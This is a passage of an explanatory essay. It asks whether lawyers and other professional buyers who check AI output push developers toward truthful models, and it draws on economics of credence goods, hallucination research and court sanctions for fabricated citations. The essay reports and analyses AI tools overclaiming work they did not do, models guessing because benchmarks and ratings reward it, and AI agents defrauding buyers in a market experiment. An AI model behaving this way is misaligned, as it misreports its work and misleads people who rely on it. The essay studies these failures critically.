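# Professional and enterprise demand as a force for truthful AI

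## What is the claim about professional customers and truthful AI?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. The harm depends a good deal on the reader. Someone who asks a chatbot about a news story usually doesn't check the answer, but a lawyer who uses one to draft a court filing has to look up every case it cites, because the lawyer signs the filing and is responsible for its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, in 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had invented.

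In *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2026) reports that users commonly accept an AI summary without following its links, and that more than two thirds of Google searches end without a click. That figure covers searches of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to how often people take a factual claim on trust. He also reports that when public broadcasters tested commercial AI systems with questions about the news, 45% of the answers had significant problems, usually missing or misleading attribution. 20% of the answers contained outdated information or a significant hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Readers cannot tell which answers have these problems if they never open the sources.

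Several writers on AI and the media now argue that customers like the lawyer will end up protecting people like the chatbot user. On this view AI will become truthful, in the sense that it avoids stating falsehoods, without anyone having intended it. No regulator has to set a standard, and no company needs a commitment to truth so long as it wants the lawyer's money. The argument runs roughly as follows:

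1. Some customers, among them lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers, check what an AI tool tells them.
2. When they rely on an output that turns out to be wrong, they lose money or standing.
3. They therefore pay for tools that make fewer errors and drop tools that make too many.
4. Companies that sell AI compete for this business by making their models more accurate.
5. The same models, or close relatives of them, run the products that everybody else uses, so everybody else gets more accurate answers too.

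If steps 1 to 4 hold, people who pay for accuracy will get accurate tools. That would be worth having, but it is a fairly ordinary market result. All the claimed benefits to the general public depend on step 5, which concerns how companies build their products and has little to do with what lawyers want.

### Who makes the argument

The other writers credit the claim to Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, whose essay on politics, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", appeared on 3 March 2026. Williams argues that social media moved influence away from experts and towards the beliefs and tastes of the mass of users, and that language models move it back. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising", used for this second effect, to the essay. His explanation is partly commercial. In a passage that the columnist Chris Roper quotes at length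 in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams writes that the pursuit of huge profits from selling expert-level intelligence "cuts against producing systems that deliver highly partisan, ideological, or misinformative content". The reputational and legal risks of dangerous or demonstrably false output also discourage such systems.

In the essay, Williams predicts an effect only "at the margin", according to a summary in the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, because most people pay little attention to politics and deeper political and economic forces matter more than any communication technology. In a later interview with Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Williams says that anyone who wants to know how AI will affect the information environment has to think about the business models of the leading AI companies. If those models change, the prediction presumably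 changes too.

The clearest version of the claim about business customers is in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), by Eric Levitz, who presents it as one of the reasons Williams and the journalist Dylan Matthews have given for optimism. A social media company sells attention, so popular falsehoods don't hurt its business. An AI company mainly sells the capacity to do economically useful work. A law firm will not pay for a model that garbles case law, and investment banks and consultancies will not pay for one that makes similar mistakes in their work. Levitz grants that a company may in principle be able to sell accuracy to firms and flattery to everyone else, but he argues that in practice it is hard to put a little bias or irrationality into a model without spoiling it for commercial use. His evidence is that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI,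 began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after a misguided update.

The Grok affair is a single episode, so it is weak evidence. It shows that a clumsy change to a model can fail badly and in public. A model that summarises contracts correctly at work but flatters its user about a business plan in the evening would not embarrass anyone, and the Grok affair gives no reason to think such a model is hard to build.

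Alex Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that developers, who are not altruistic, build first for their most important users, businesses, whose knowledge workers need models that are "accurate and fact-based in order to be useful". As a result, Kotran argues, people who turn to a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed get better sources. Kotran's answer to the question in the title is "Definitely maybe".

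Two related arguments reach a similar conclusion without relying on professional customers. Richard Hanania, writing in UnHerd in April 2026, argues that people in general pay for AI models because they want accurate representations of the world. If he is right, step 5 is unnecessary, because ordinary users already apply the pressure. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the professional version has the advantage of not needing that assumption.

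Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that AI models learn from very similar bodies of text and so converge on similar answers, even when an answer annoys the person asking or the company's owner. The accuracy of today's chatbots is therefore hard to cite as evidence that customers are pushing companies to make AI truthful. Vox reports a study of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests that users of X put to Grok and to a rival chatbot, Perplexity. The two agreed in a majority of cases and strongly diverged in only a small fraction. When the researchers reached Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. These results are encouraging, but one would also expect them from shared training text, even if the chatbots had no professional customers. Evidence for the claim about professional customers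 has to show that accuracy improves where customers check it, and that their checking causes the improvement.

### Kinds of error

"Accuracy" covers several things, and customers are much better at detecting some failures than others. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool whether a client can sue over a faulty boiler, and the tool returns a short memo that cites six cases.

One of the six cases the memo cites may not exist. A search of any case database exposes such a fabricated citation within a minute. Another may be real but cited for something the court never held, and the lawyer has to read the judgment to find this misattribution. Both errors are hallucinations, but they differ in verification cost, the time or money needed to find out whether an answer is right.

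The memo may also express the wrong level of confidence. Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. When confidence is too low, abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know") is better than answering. A customer cannot tell from a single memo that a tool is badly calibrated, and would have to record how confident the tool was in each answer and whether it was correct.

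If the lawyer mentions in the request that the client surely has a good case, the tool may simply agree in the memo. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. Bocconi University lists agreeing with users even when the response is incorrect as a known limitation of language models. Finally, the memo may end with an assurance that the tool has verified all six citations when it opened only two. This is overclaiming, which means reporting more success, certainty or completed work than the facts warrant.

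Many lawyers would put the question to a professional tool, a product built for one occupation that usually combines a general model with a specialist database. These tools commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches documents from the database and the model answers from them instead of relying on memory alone. This makes the model less likely to invent cases, but it can still misread real ones.

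### Truthful and honest

Overclaiming shows the difference between truthfulness and honesty, which everyday speech tends to blur. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. One tests for truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, and for honesty by comparing it with the system's belief. It is unclear what "belief" means for a machine, so it is safer to speak of what the system internally represents as true.

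A model can be honest and still say something false, as when it cites a decision as good law because its training text ends before a higher court overturned it. In the boiler memo, all six cases might hold up, but the assurance about verification would still be false and dishonest because it misreports what the tool did. A lawyer who looked up every case would not discover this.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard. It requires no theory of machine belief, and it is more demanding, since a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest, while an honest one may be sincerely wrong. It also avoids what they call "strategic delusion", in which a system that must pass honesty checks has an incentive to believe falsehoods it is rewarded for stating. Because perfect truthfulness is impossible to achieve, they propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods",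 meaning claims that carry too high a risk of being wrong, when a system built with the technology of its day ought to have noticed that risk. They want certification bodies to assess whole systems and adjudicators to rule on challenged statements.

The argument is that paying professional clients will create much of the pressure for truthful AI without being asked to. Clients compare an AI's statements with the facts, so any pressure they exert is toward truthfulness. That pressure won't necessarily make the AI honest as well. Evans and colleagues describe a near-guarantee of honesty for a fully truthful system, but it doesn't extend to a system that merely makes fewer detectable errors.

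### What training on ratings rewards

The main reason to doubt that markets will make AI truthful is how companies train their models. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. Bocconi University points out that the great majority of those pages come from blogs and forums that nobody checked for accuracy. At this stage, a model reproduces what people tend to write. Evans and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which would output the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

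Then comes post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. In the standard arrangement the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the company fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

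1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a probability of about 88%. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The formula doesn't include truth, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters notice it.

Training on ratings rewards what looks right to the rater, so an error that the rater misses scores as well as a correct answer. Suppose raters give 8 points to an answer that seems right, 0 to one they catch in an error, and 4 to a plain "I don't know". If the model has probability *p* of being right, and raters catch a fraction *d* of errors, a guess scores on average 8 × (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*). When raters catch every error, guessing scores higher than "I don't know" only if the model is more likely right than wrong. When they catch one error in five, guessing always scores higher, because even a guess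 that is certain to be wrong averages 6.4 points. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that training on feedback such as clicks could produce "optimised falsehoods", perhaps without the developers' knowledge. They also expected raters to fall behind as models improve, until people are as poorly placed to judge an AI's statements as a hunter-gatherer would be to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

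The same paper, however, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training on ratings, among the methods that could make models more truthful. This is consistent because ratings favour truth when raters can recognise it, and otherwise favour plausibility. The case for professional customers rests on *d*, because lawyers catch more errors than casual users do and have more reason to look for them. Their influence still depends on what happens after an error is found, and on whose products change.

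### Three tests

The argument works only if customers can detect errors. An opinion piece in the Indian business newspaper Mint, *AI’s expertise paradox mustn’t get lost in India’s enthusiasm for AI diffusion*, observes that people without expertise cannot distinguish a language model's fluent, confident output from knowledge. Professionals are therefore better able than the public to detect errors, but even they cannot always do so. Some professional advice is a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a tax opinion that no authority ever examines may be wrong for decades without harming anyone who relied on it.

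The company that made the model must also bear some of the loss from an error. When a judge fines a lawyer, the AI developer pays nothing, and the lawyer may have bought the tool from a vendor that licensed the model. The developer bears that loss only if customers leave, complain or sue. Matthews thinks the prospect of large payouts to people harmed by sycophantic chatbots is already pushing companies to train against sycophancy, though with the caveat "I don't know that".

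Lastly, the improvement must reach people beyond the customers who paid for it. Levitz, in Vox, concedes that a company struggling to win business clients might turn to consumers and make its model as flattering as possible, much as social media platforms pursued engagement. Even a company that serves both markets could reserve its database, checking software and most careful model for the expensive product. The people with the most at stake may be those who represent themselves in court using a free chatbot, since they need the cases it cites to be real as much as any law firm does.

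## Why would a customer who checks answers change what sellers build?

A law firm and a person without a lawyer can ask the same model the same question and get the same memo. The firm can check whether the memo is right, but the other reader mostly can't. Economists would class the memo as a different kind of product for each of them, and only a buyer who can check it gives the seller much reason to make it accurate.

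### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good before they pay, but they learn the quality of an experience good only by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an experience good. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example, because the car runs again but the owner doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

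An AI answer is an experience good if the buyer can judge its quality after paying for it, and a credence good if the buyer can't. A lawyer pays for a research tool before seeing its answers, but can look up the cases and learn within a few hours how good an answer was. A self-represented litigant can also search for the case names, but may not be able to tell whether a judgment supports the point. A single memo can contain both claims the buyer can check and claims the buyer can't. In the boiler example, the lawyer can check the six cases, but can't check the assurance that the tool verified them unless the vendor supplies a record.

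*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the old part in the boot of the car. This makes it hard for the mechanic to overcharge, which in the paper means charging for a replacement that was never made. An owner who knows about cars can also see whether the old part was faulty. A tool that reports six verified citations after opening two documents has done something close to overcharging, and a log of the documents it opened would make this harder, as the old part does for the mechanic.

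A Swiss study of seven major operations found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of them than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may differ from other patients in health and in willingness to have surgery, but the figures fit the idea that sellers behave better towards customers who can judge the advice. They fit less well with the claim that such customers protect everyone else, because surgeons could tell which patients were doctors, and the other patients still had more operations.

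### What happens when buyers cannot tell

A careful AI tool costs more to run than a careless one, but its seller can't charge more if buyers can't tell the two apart. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed where this leads with an example about used cars, given here in dollars. Cars are worth between nothing and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $10,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price falls to $6,000, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

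Akerlof points out that when buyers judge a product by the average of its market, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. AI companies face a similar incentive, although they can decide how much to spend on accuracy, while the owner of a used car is stuck with its quality. A vendor that paid for a better case database would improve the reputation of AI research tools in general and might recover little of the expense.

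Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and professional licences among the institutions that counteract the problem. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when that threat is enough. In their model, no court enforces promises about quality. Buyers can't tell before purchase whether a product exceeds some minimum quality, but they find out by using it and tell one another at no cost. A firm that sells poor quality at the price of good quality profits once, then loses those customers for good. It stays honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain.

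If competition pushes the price of a high-quality product down to what it costs to make, a firm has no future profits to lose by cheating, so it cheats. Buyers therefore have to pay more than that cost to get the quality they want.

A simplified version of the model shows why checking matters. Suppose a vendor can save *s* dollars a year per customer by cutting back on accuracy, and customers notice after *T* years and leave. At an interest rate *r*, the vendor does better by staying accurate only if its yearly profit per customer exceeds

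*s* × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1).

Suppose a seller can save $100 a year by making a less accurate product, and interest is 5%. If customers would notice within a year, a profit of just over $5 a year on the accurate product is enough to keep the seller from switching. If they would take ten years, the profit has to be about $63 a year, and if they would never notice, no profit is large enough. Customers who check answers shorten this delay, which gives sellers a reason to build a more accurate product. They have more influence if they talk to each other. Klein and Leffler note that the price premium needed to maintain quality is higher when word travels imperfectly.

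Competition between AI companies can help or hurt quality. A price war removes the profits that make a reputation worth keeping. Competition on quality is more helpful, according to Wolitzky's theoretical paper *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (2026), in which prices are fixed and buyers see only a noisy signal of each seller's quality. A firm choosing among similarly priced AI subscriptions after a short trial is in roughly that position. A lone seller would cut quality if the buyer always bought, so the buyer must sometimes walk away. With more sellers, each has less to gain from cutting quality, because a worse product is less likely to look like the best one on offer. Buyers can then be more trusting, and if competition is strong enough, quality rises as well. But competition only helps if buyers can learn something about quality. If the signals are too noisy, nobody trades,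 however many sellers there are.

An experiment with AI agents suggests what can happen when customers can't check the answers they buy. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) put language models in the roles of buyer and expert seller in credence-goods markets, where buyers can't judge the quality of what they need or receive. In one-off dealings between AI agents, only a liability rule made the market work. Without one, and without explicit instructions to care about the other side, the AI sellers always defrauded their customers. Markets with human buyers and sellers did better when no rule protected the buyer. The agents were playing an economic game, so the experiment is weak evidence of how AI companies treat clients, but the result is consistent with the theory that a market needs liability when buyers can neither check the service nor return to the same seller. Whether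 the companies that make AI tools are held liable depends on contracts and insurance.

### When checking pays

Being able to check is not the same as checking. Let *p* be the chance that an answer contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. A buyer who doesn't check expects to lose *p* × *L*. A buyer who checks pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* to the errors that the check misses. Checking is cheaper only if

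*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In other words, the error rate has to be higher than *c* / (*d* × *L*).

In an illustrative example, an error in a filing would cost a lawyer $5,000 in fines, lost fees and embarrassment. Looking up a cited case costs $5 of the lawyer's time and always shows whether the case exists, so it is worth doing as long as more than 1 citation in 1,000 is fabricated. Reading the judgment to see whether it supports the point costs $100, and the lawyer notices only four in five misattributions. That check is no longer worth doing once fewer than 1 citation in 40 is misattributed.

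The $5,000 figure holds only if every error the lawyer misses does damage, and an error that nobody notices may cost the lawyer nothing. If opposing counsel and the court would find only half of the missed errors, the expected loss is $2,500 and the break-even rates double.

| Error | Cost of a check | Chance the check finds it | Break-even rate if every missed error costs $5,000 | Break-even rate if only half ever surface |
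|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | $5 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Misattribution | $100 | 80% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 20 |

When the error rate is below break-even, a lawyer who considers only the expected costs files the memo unchecked, and errors surface only if someone else, such as opposing counsel, finds them. If 1 citation in 50 is a misattribution, a memo that cites six cases still has about an 11% chance of containing at least one, but reading all six judgments would cost $600 and prevent an average loss of $480. Lawyers have a professional duty to check regardless of these sums, but the temptation to skip the check grows as the tools improve and checking prevents smaller losses.

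The seller's incentive weakens at about the same point. A vendor that has cut misattributions to 1 in 50 will win few customers by spending more to reach 1 in 100, since few customers are reading the judgments. On these figures, checking would keep pushing sellers to reduce fabricated citations until they were 25 times rarer than misattributions. Fabricated citations should therefore disappear first, but this gives no reason to expect that all errors will.

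The inequality undervalues checking because it counts only the errors that a check catches. Each check also gives the buyer evidence of how reliable the tool is, which is useful for every later answer. A large firm may therefore check a sample of citations even when checking all of them doesn't pay. This is expensive when errors are rare. To distinguish a tool that fabricates 1 citation in 1,000 from one that fabricates 2, the firm might look up 5,000 citations from each, at a cost of $25,000 per tool. It would expect about five fabrications in one sample and ten in the other, which is barely enough to tell the tools apart.

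### When a tool should answer at all

A seller can also reduce errors by having the tool abstain. Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to the customer, a wrong one costs *L*, and "I don't know" is worth nothing either way. If the tool has a well-calibrated confidence *q* in its answer, then answering is worth *q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *L* on average. This is positive only if

*q* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

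If a right answer saves a lawyer $200 of research and a wrong one costs $5,000, the tool should answer only when it is more than about 96% confident. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one saves, the threshold is 50%. If wrong answers cost nothing, the tool should always guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers mostly test their models in ways that don't penalize wrong answers. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A typical benchmark, a standard test that companies use to compare models, gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but judging by its marking guide, "I don't know" could score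 below a fair answer with some hallucination in it. In a plain-language account of the research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that scoreboards based only on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess.

Human ratings can have the same effect, since raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A lawyer who has had to apologise to a judge for relying on a wrong answer would presumably be less swayed by confidence and fluency.

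Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. This is the customer's rule with *B* set at 1 point. The penalty is 1 point at a 50% threshold, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. At the lawyer's threshold of about 96%, it is 25 points, which is the ratio of $5,000 to $200.

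Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. The problem is easier with professional customers. The vendor of a legal tool knows roughly how its customers use answers and how much a bad citation would hurt them, and can write a confidence threshold into the tool's standing instructions. Kalai and colleagues point out that without a stated threshold, no single model is best for everyone unless it is always right. A model that suits a lawyer would say "I don't know" too often for someone who just wants a best guess.

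A later paper by the same authors, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the gap between models that do well on benchmarks and models that would suit the lawyer. It compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Even so, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone.

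They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%, while the share of wrong ones fell from about 28% to about 9%. The safeguard would therefore lower the model's score on a benchmark that counts only right answers, but it makes the model much better at the lawyer's stakes. The lawyer would lose an average of about $1,260 per answer without the safeguard and about $330 with it, which is still too much to use the model unchecked. SimpleQA consists of obscure questions, so these losses overstate what a lawyer would face on routine work, and the comparison between the two versions is more informative than either figure.

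When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested, so a developer who wanted a high score would have had a reason to adopt it. Without the safeguard, the models still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining every time.

Stating a threshold also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, and then gave it the option to abstain. Without a stated threshold, Gemma tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%. With one, Gemma followed it only partly, because it weighted its own confidence about two thirds as heavily as the threshold. A vendor that wanted the lawyer's 96% from a model like this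 would need to do more than put the number in the instructions.

How much customers' spending could reduce guessing depends on why models guess. Part of the cause is missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues prove that after its first stage of training, a model will tend to get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of birthdays. References to published works usually appear many times, so this result doesn't explain fabricated citations well. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalogue, and that a database of titles is more reliable. A seller can buy a database, but when a search finds nothing, training for benchmarks still encourages the model to guess.

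*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't measure how much each contributes. If models invent citations mainly because developers reward guessing, a developer that wants the legal market can change the rewards fairly quickly. But if the models can't tell what they know from what they don't, customers have to wait for better research, however much they offer to pay.

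### How good checking can replace accuracy

A customer who checks answers may not demand accurate ones, because a buyer who catches every error never suffers the $5,000 loss. That buyer loses only the time it takes to throw out a bad citation and find a good one.

Suppose a fabricated citation costs a lawyer $5,000 if it is filed and $50 in rework if it is caught first, and that looking up a citation costs $5. A tool that cuts fabrications from 2% to 1% of citations saves an average of $50 per citation for a lawyer who files memos unchecked, but only 50 cents for one who looks up every case. The lawyer who doesn't check therefore has far more to gain from the better tool, but has no way of recognising that it is better. The lawyer who checks would still pay to avoid the $5 look-ups, but could safely give them up only after learning that fabrications had become very rare, which takes a great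 many look-ups.

Checking also changes how often the customer wants the tool to answer. If every answer goes through a $5 check that catches every error, then answering is worth 200*q* − 50(1 − *q*) − 5 dollars on average, which is positive once *q*, the tool's confidence, exceeds 22%. The lawyer who checks should therefore prefer a tool that offers speculative leads over one that answers only when it is at least 96% confident. Professional demand of this kind would reward guessing, much as the benchmarks do.

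This result depends on the check being cheap and catching every error. For misattributions, where a check costs $100 and misses one error in five, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 92%. Reducing the error rate by one percentage point is then worth about $10 per citation, even to a lawyer who reads every judgment, compared with 50 cents for fabrications. Customers who check have the strongest reason to pay for accuracy on errors that their own checks are slow to find and often miss, but these are also the errors on which they find it hardest to compare sellers.

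## What have courts done about fabricated citations, and has it worked?

Litigation is a nearly ideal test of whether checking makes AI output more accurate. Clients pay lawyers to find faults in the other side's briefs, and a judge who confirms a fault can fine the lawyer who signed the brief or even end the case. Anyone with a case database can look up a citation in about a minute. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), for example, the plaintiff pointed out that a federal government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases, and the judge checked and agreed. If checking can't eliminate fabricated citations in court filings, it is unlikely to eliminate errors that are harder to find.

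Scientific papers, unlike court filings, have no opposing counsel to check their citations. The Decoder reports in *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026, and publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. Court cases involving AI errors also multiplied over those years, so the prospect of an opponent checking didn't stop people from filing fabricated citations, though it did make it more likely that somebody would notice them.

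### The duty to check

The brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited seven cases that did not exist, as Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a later decision on fabricated citations. One of the seven, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge on its panel. In June 2023 the judge in *Mata* attached the invented opinion to the order punishing the lawyers. Westlaw and Lexis, the main American case databases, then loaded the opinion as if it were real, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed it within a few days.

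The judge could apply an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* (Goble, 2026) explains that the rule dates from 1938 and that its drafters tightened it in 1983 after finding that it had not deterred abuse. A lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that a reasonable inquiry requires, at a minimum, reading the cases one cites and so confirming that they exist.

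Rule 11 also limits sanctions to what is needed to deter the lawyer from repeating the conduct and others in a similar position from doing the same. New York's federal judges must also find bad faith before they impose sanctions on their own initiative. They can find it when a lawyer suspects that the citations are false and avoids finding out.

Courts have disagreed about whether AI requires new rules. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many commenters said existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the idea. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

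Ontario also requires a certificate that every cited case is authentic. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, objects that a self-represented litigant who doesn't know that AI invents cases will sign it in good faith. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker and so has an interest in the question, but the objection is sound. A certificate gives someone who already knows that AI invents cases a reason to check, but does little for anyone else.

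### From fines to lost cases

In June 2025 a lawyer for Affable Avenue, a defendant in a New York trademark dispute, filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant spotted the errors within two days and asked for the brief to be withdrawn. Affable's lawyer instead asked the other lawyer to check a corrected version, and falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem. When the judge demanded an explanation, Affable's lawyer sent one that attributed a sentence from an article about *Mata* to *Mata* itself. A third filing cited another nonexistent case.

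In February 2026, Judge Failla responded to fabricated citations in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* by entering default judgment against Affable, which lost without a ruling on its defence. Affable's lawyer said the brief had gone through three rounds of review by AI programs, but admitted never fully checking its citations in person, partly because of the "prohibitive cost" of subscribing to a commercial database. Failla didn't believe much of this account. She wrote that even if it were all true, the lawyer would have broken Rule 11 by citing cases without reading them. The lawyer had also admitted that a bar association library offered access to Westlaw and Lexis.

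In October 2026, Judge Failla ordered Affable's lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors. Affable's lawyer argued that the investigation had been unnecessary. Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to point out an opponent's faulty citations, according to The National Law Review (2026), which describes the effect as "deputizing one's adversary". Awards like this make it more likely that an error will surface after its author has missed it, because opposing lawyers can now expect payment for finding it. Payment can be slow and partial, however. This award came more than 15 months after the errors were discovered, and Failla had cut the fees by 10%, largely because Affable's lawyer was a solo practitioner with limited means.

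Large firms have made the same mistakes. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that in December 2025 an Illinois court sanctioned a firm of about 440 lawyers $50,000 and one of its partners, who had used ChatGPT, $10,000. The lead lawyer maintained that only one of the brief's 58 citations was false. The other side then found fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims. Several of the firm's lawyers, including the partner, had published articles about the danger of using AI without checking its output. The judge considered the lawyers' conduct after the errors came to light more serious than the errors themselves. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, apparently describing the same case, puts the total at $59,500 and reports that it went to the firm that found the errors.

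In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the highest-earning law firms in the United States, apologised in an emergency letter to a New York bankruptcy court for a motion that contained 42 AI fabrications. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* (2026) notes that the firm pays its first-year lawyers $225,000, so it is very unlikely that the fabrications were caused by a lack of money to check citations.

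Some judges have reached for heavier penalties:

- A federal court in Oregon dismissed a family's lawsuit over a winery after an out-of-state lawyer filed more than 20 fake citations and quotations. That lawyer had to pay $15,500, and a local lawyer who had failed to take a meaningful part in the case had to pay 15% of a further $94,704 in costs and fees, as Mealey's reports in *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026).
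- A federal judge in Mississippi cancelled a civil trial because both sides had cited fake cases, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). The judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from the district for two years, The Straits Times adds in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).
- In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had filed invented cases, then invented quotations in the reply, and had also neglected clients.

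Judges make these errors too. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi whose law clerk had used AI on an order that cited a nonexistent decision, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

Most of these lawyers had used general chatbots, or the court never established which tool they used. *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, involved a professional tool. A court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky had a staff member upload trial documents to CoCounsel, an AI product that Thomson Reuters sells through Westlaw, and then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made the judges suspicious. Every case the brief cited was real, but three quotations appeared in none of the sources, and the brief said the court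 had reversed a sentencing decision that it had upheld.

The errors in *Farris* were all misattributions, as one would expect from a tool that draws on a real case database. The judges held that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer. They removed the lawyer from the appeal, refused payment for the work and sent the opinion to the disciplinary authorities.

Courts outside the United States also deal with fabricated citations, under different rules. In June 2026 the Ontario Law Society Tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs over a written argument, drafted by an earlier version of Grok, that contained fabricated citations and invented legal principles. The adjudicators complained that a language model is "strongly predisposed to giving an answer — any answer — rather than admitting ignorance." In the UK, a self-represented claimant cited four fabricated cases to the First-tier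 Tribunal in January 2026 in *Huish v HMRC*, a dispute with the tax authority. Charlotin's database of such cases lists no penalty for the claimant.

### How often a fine follows

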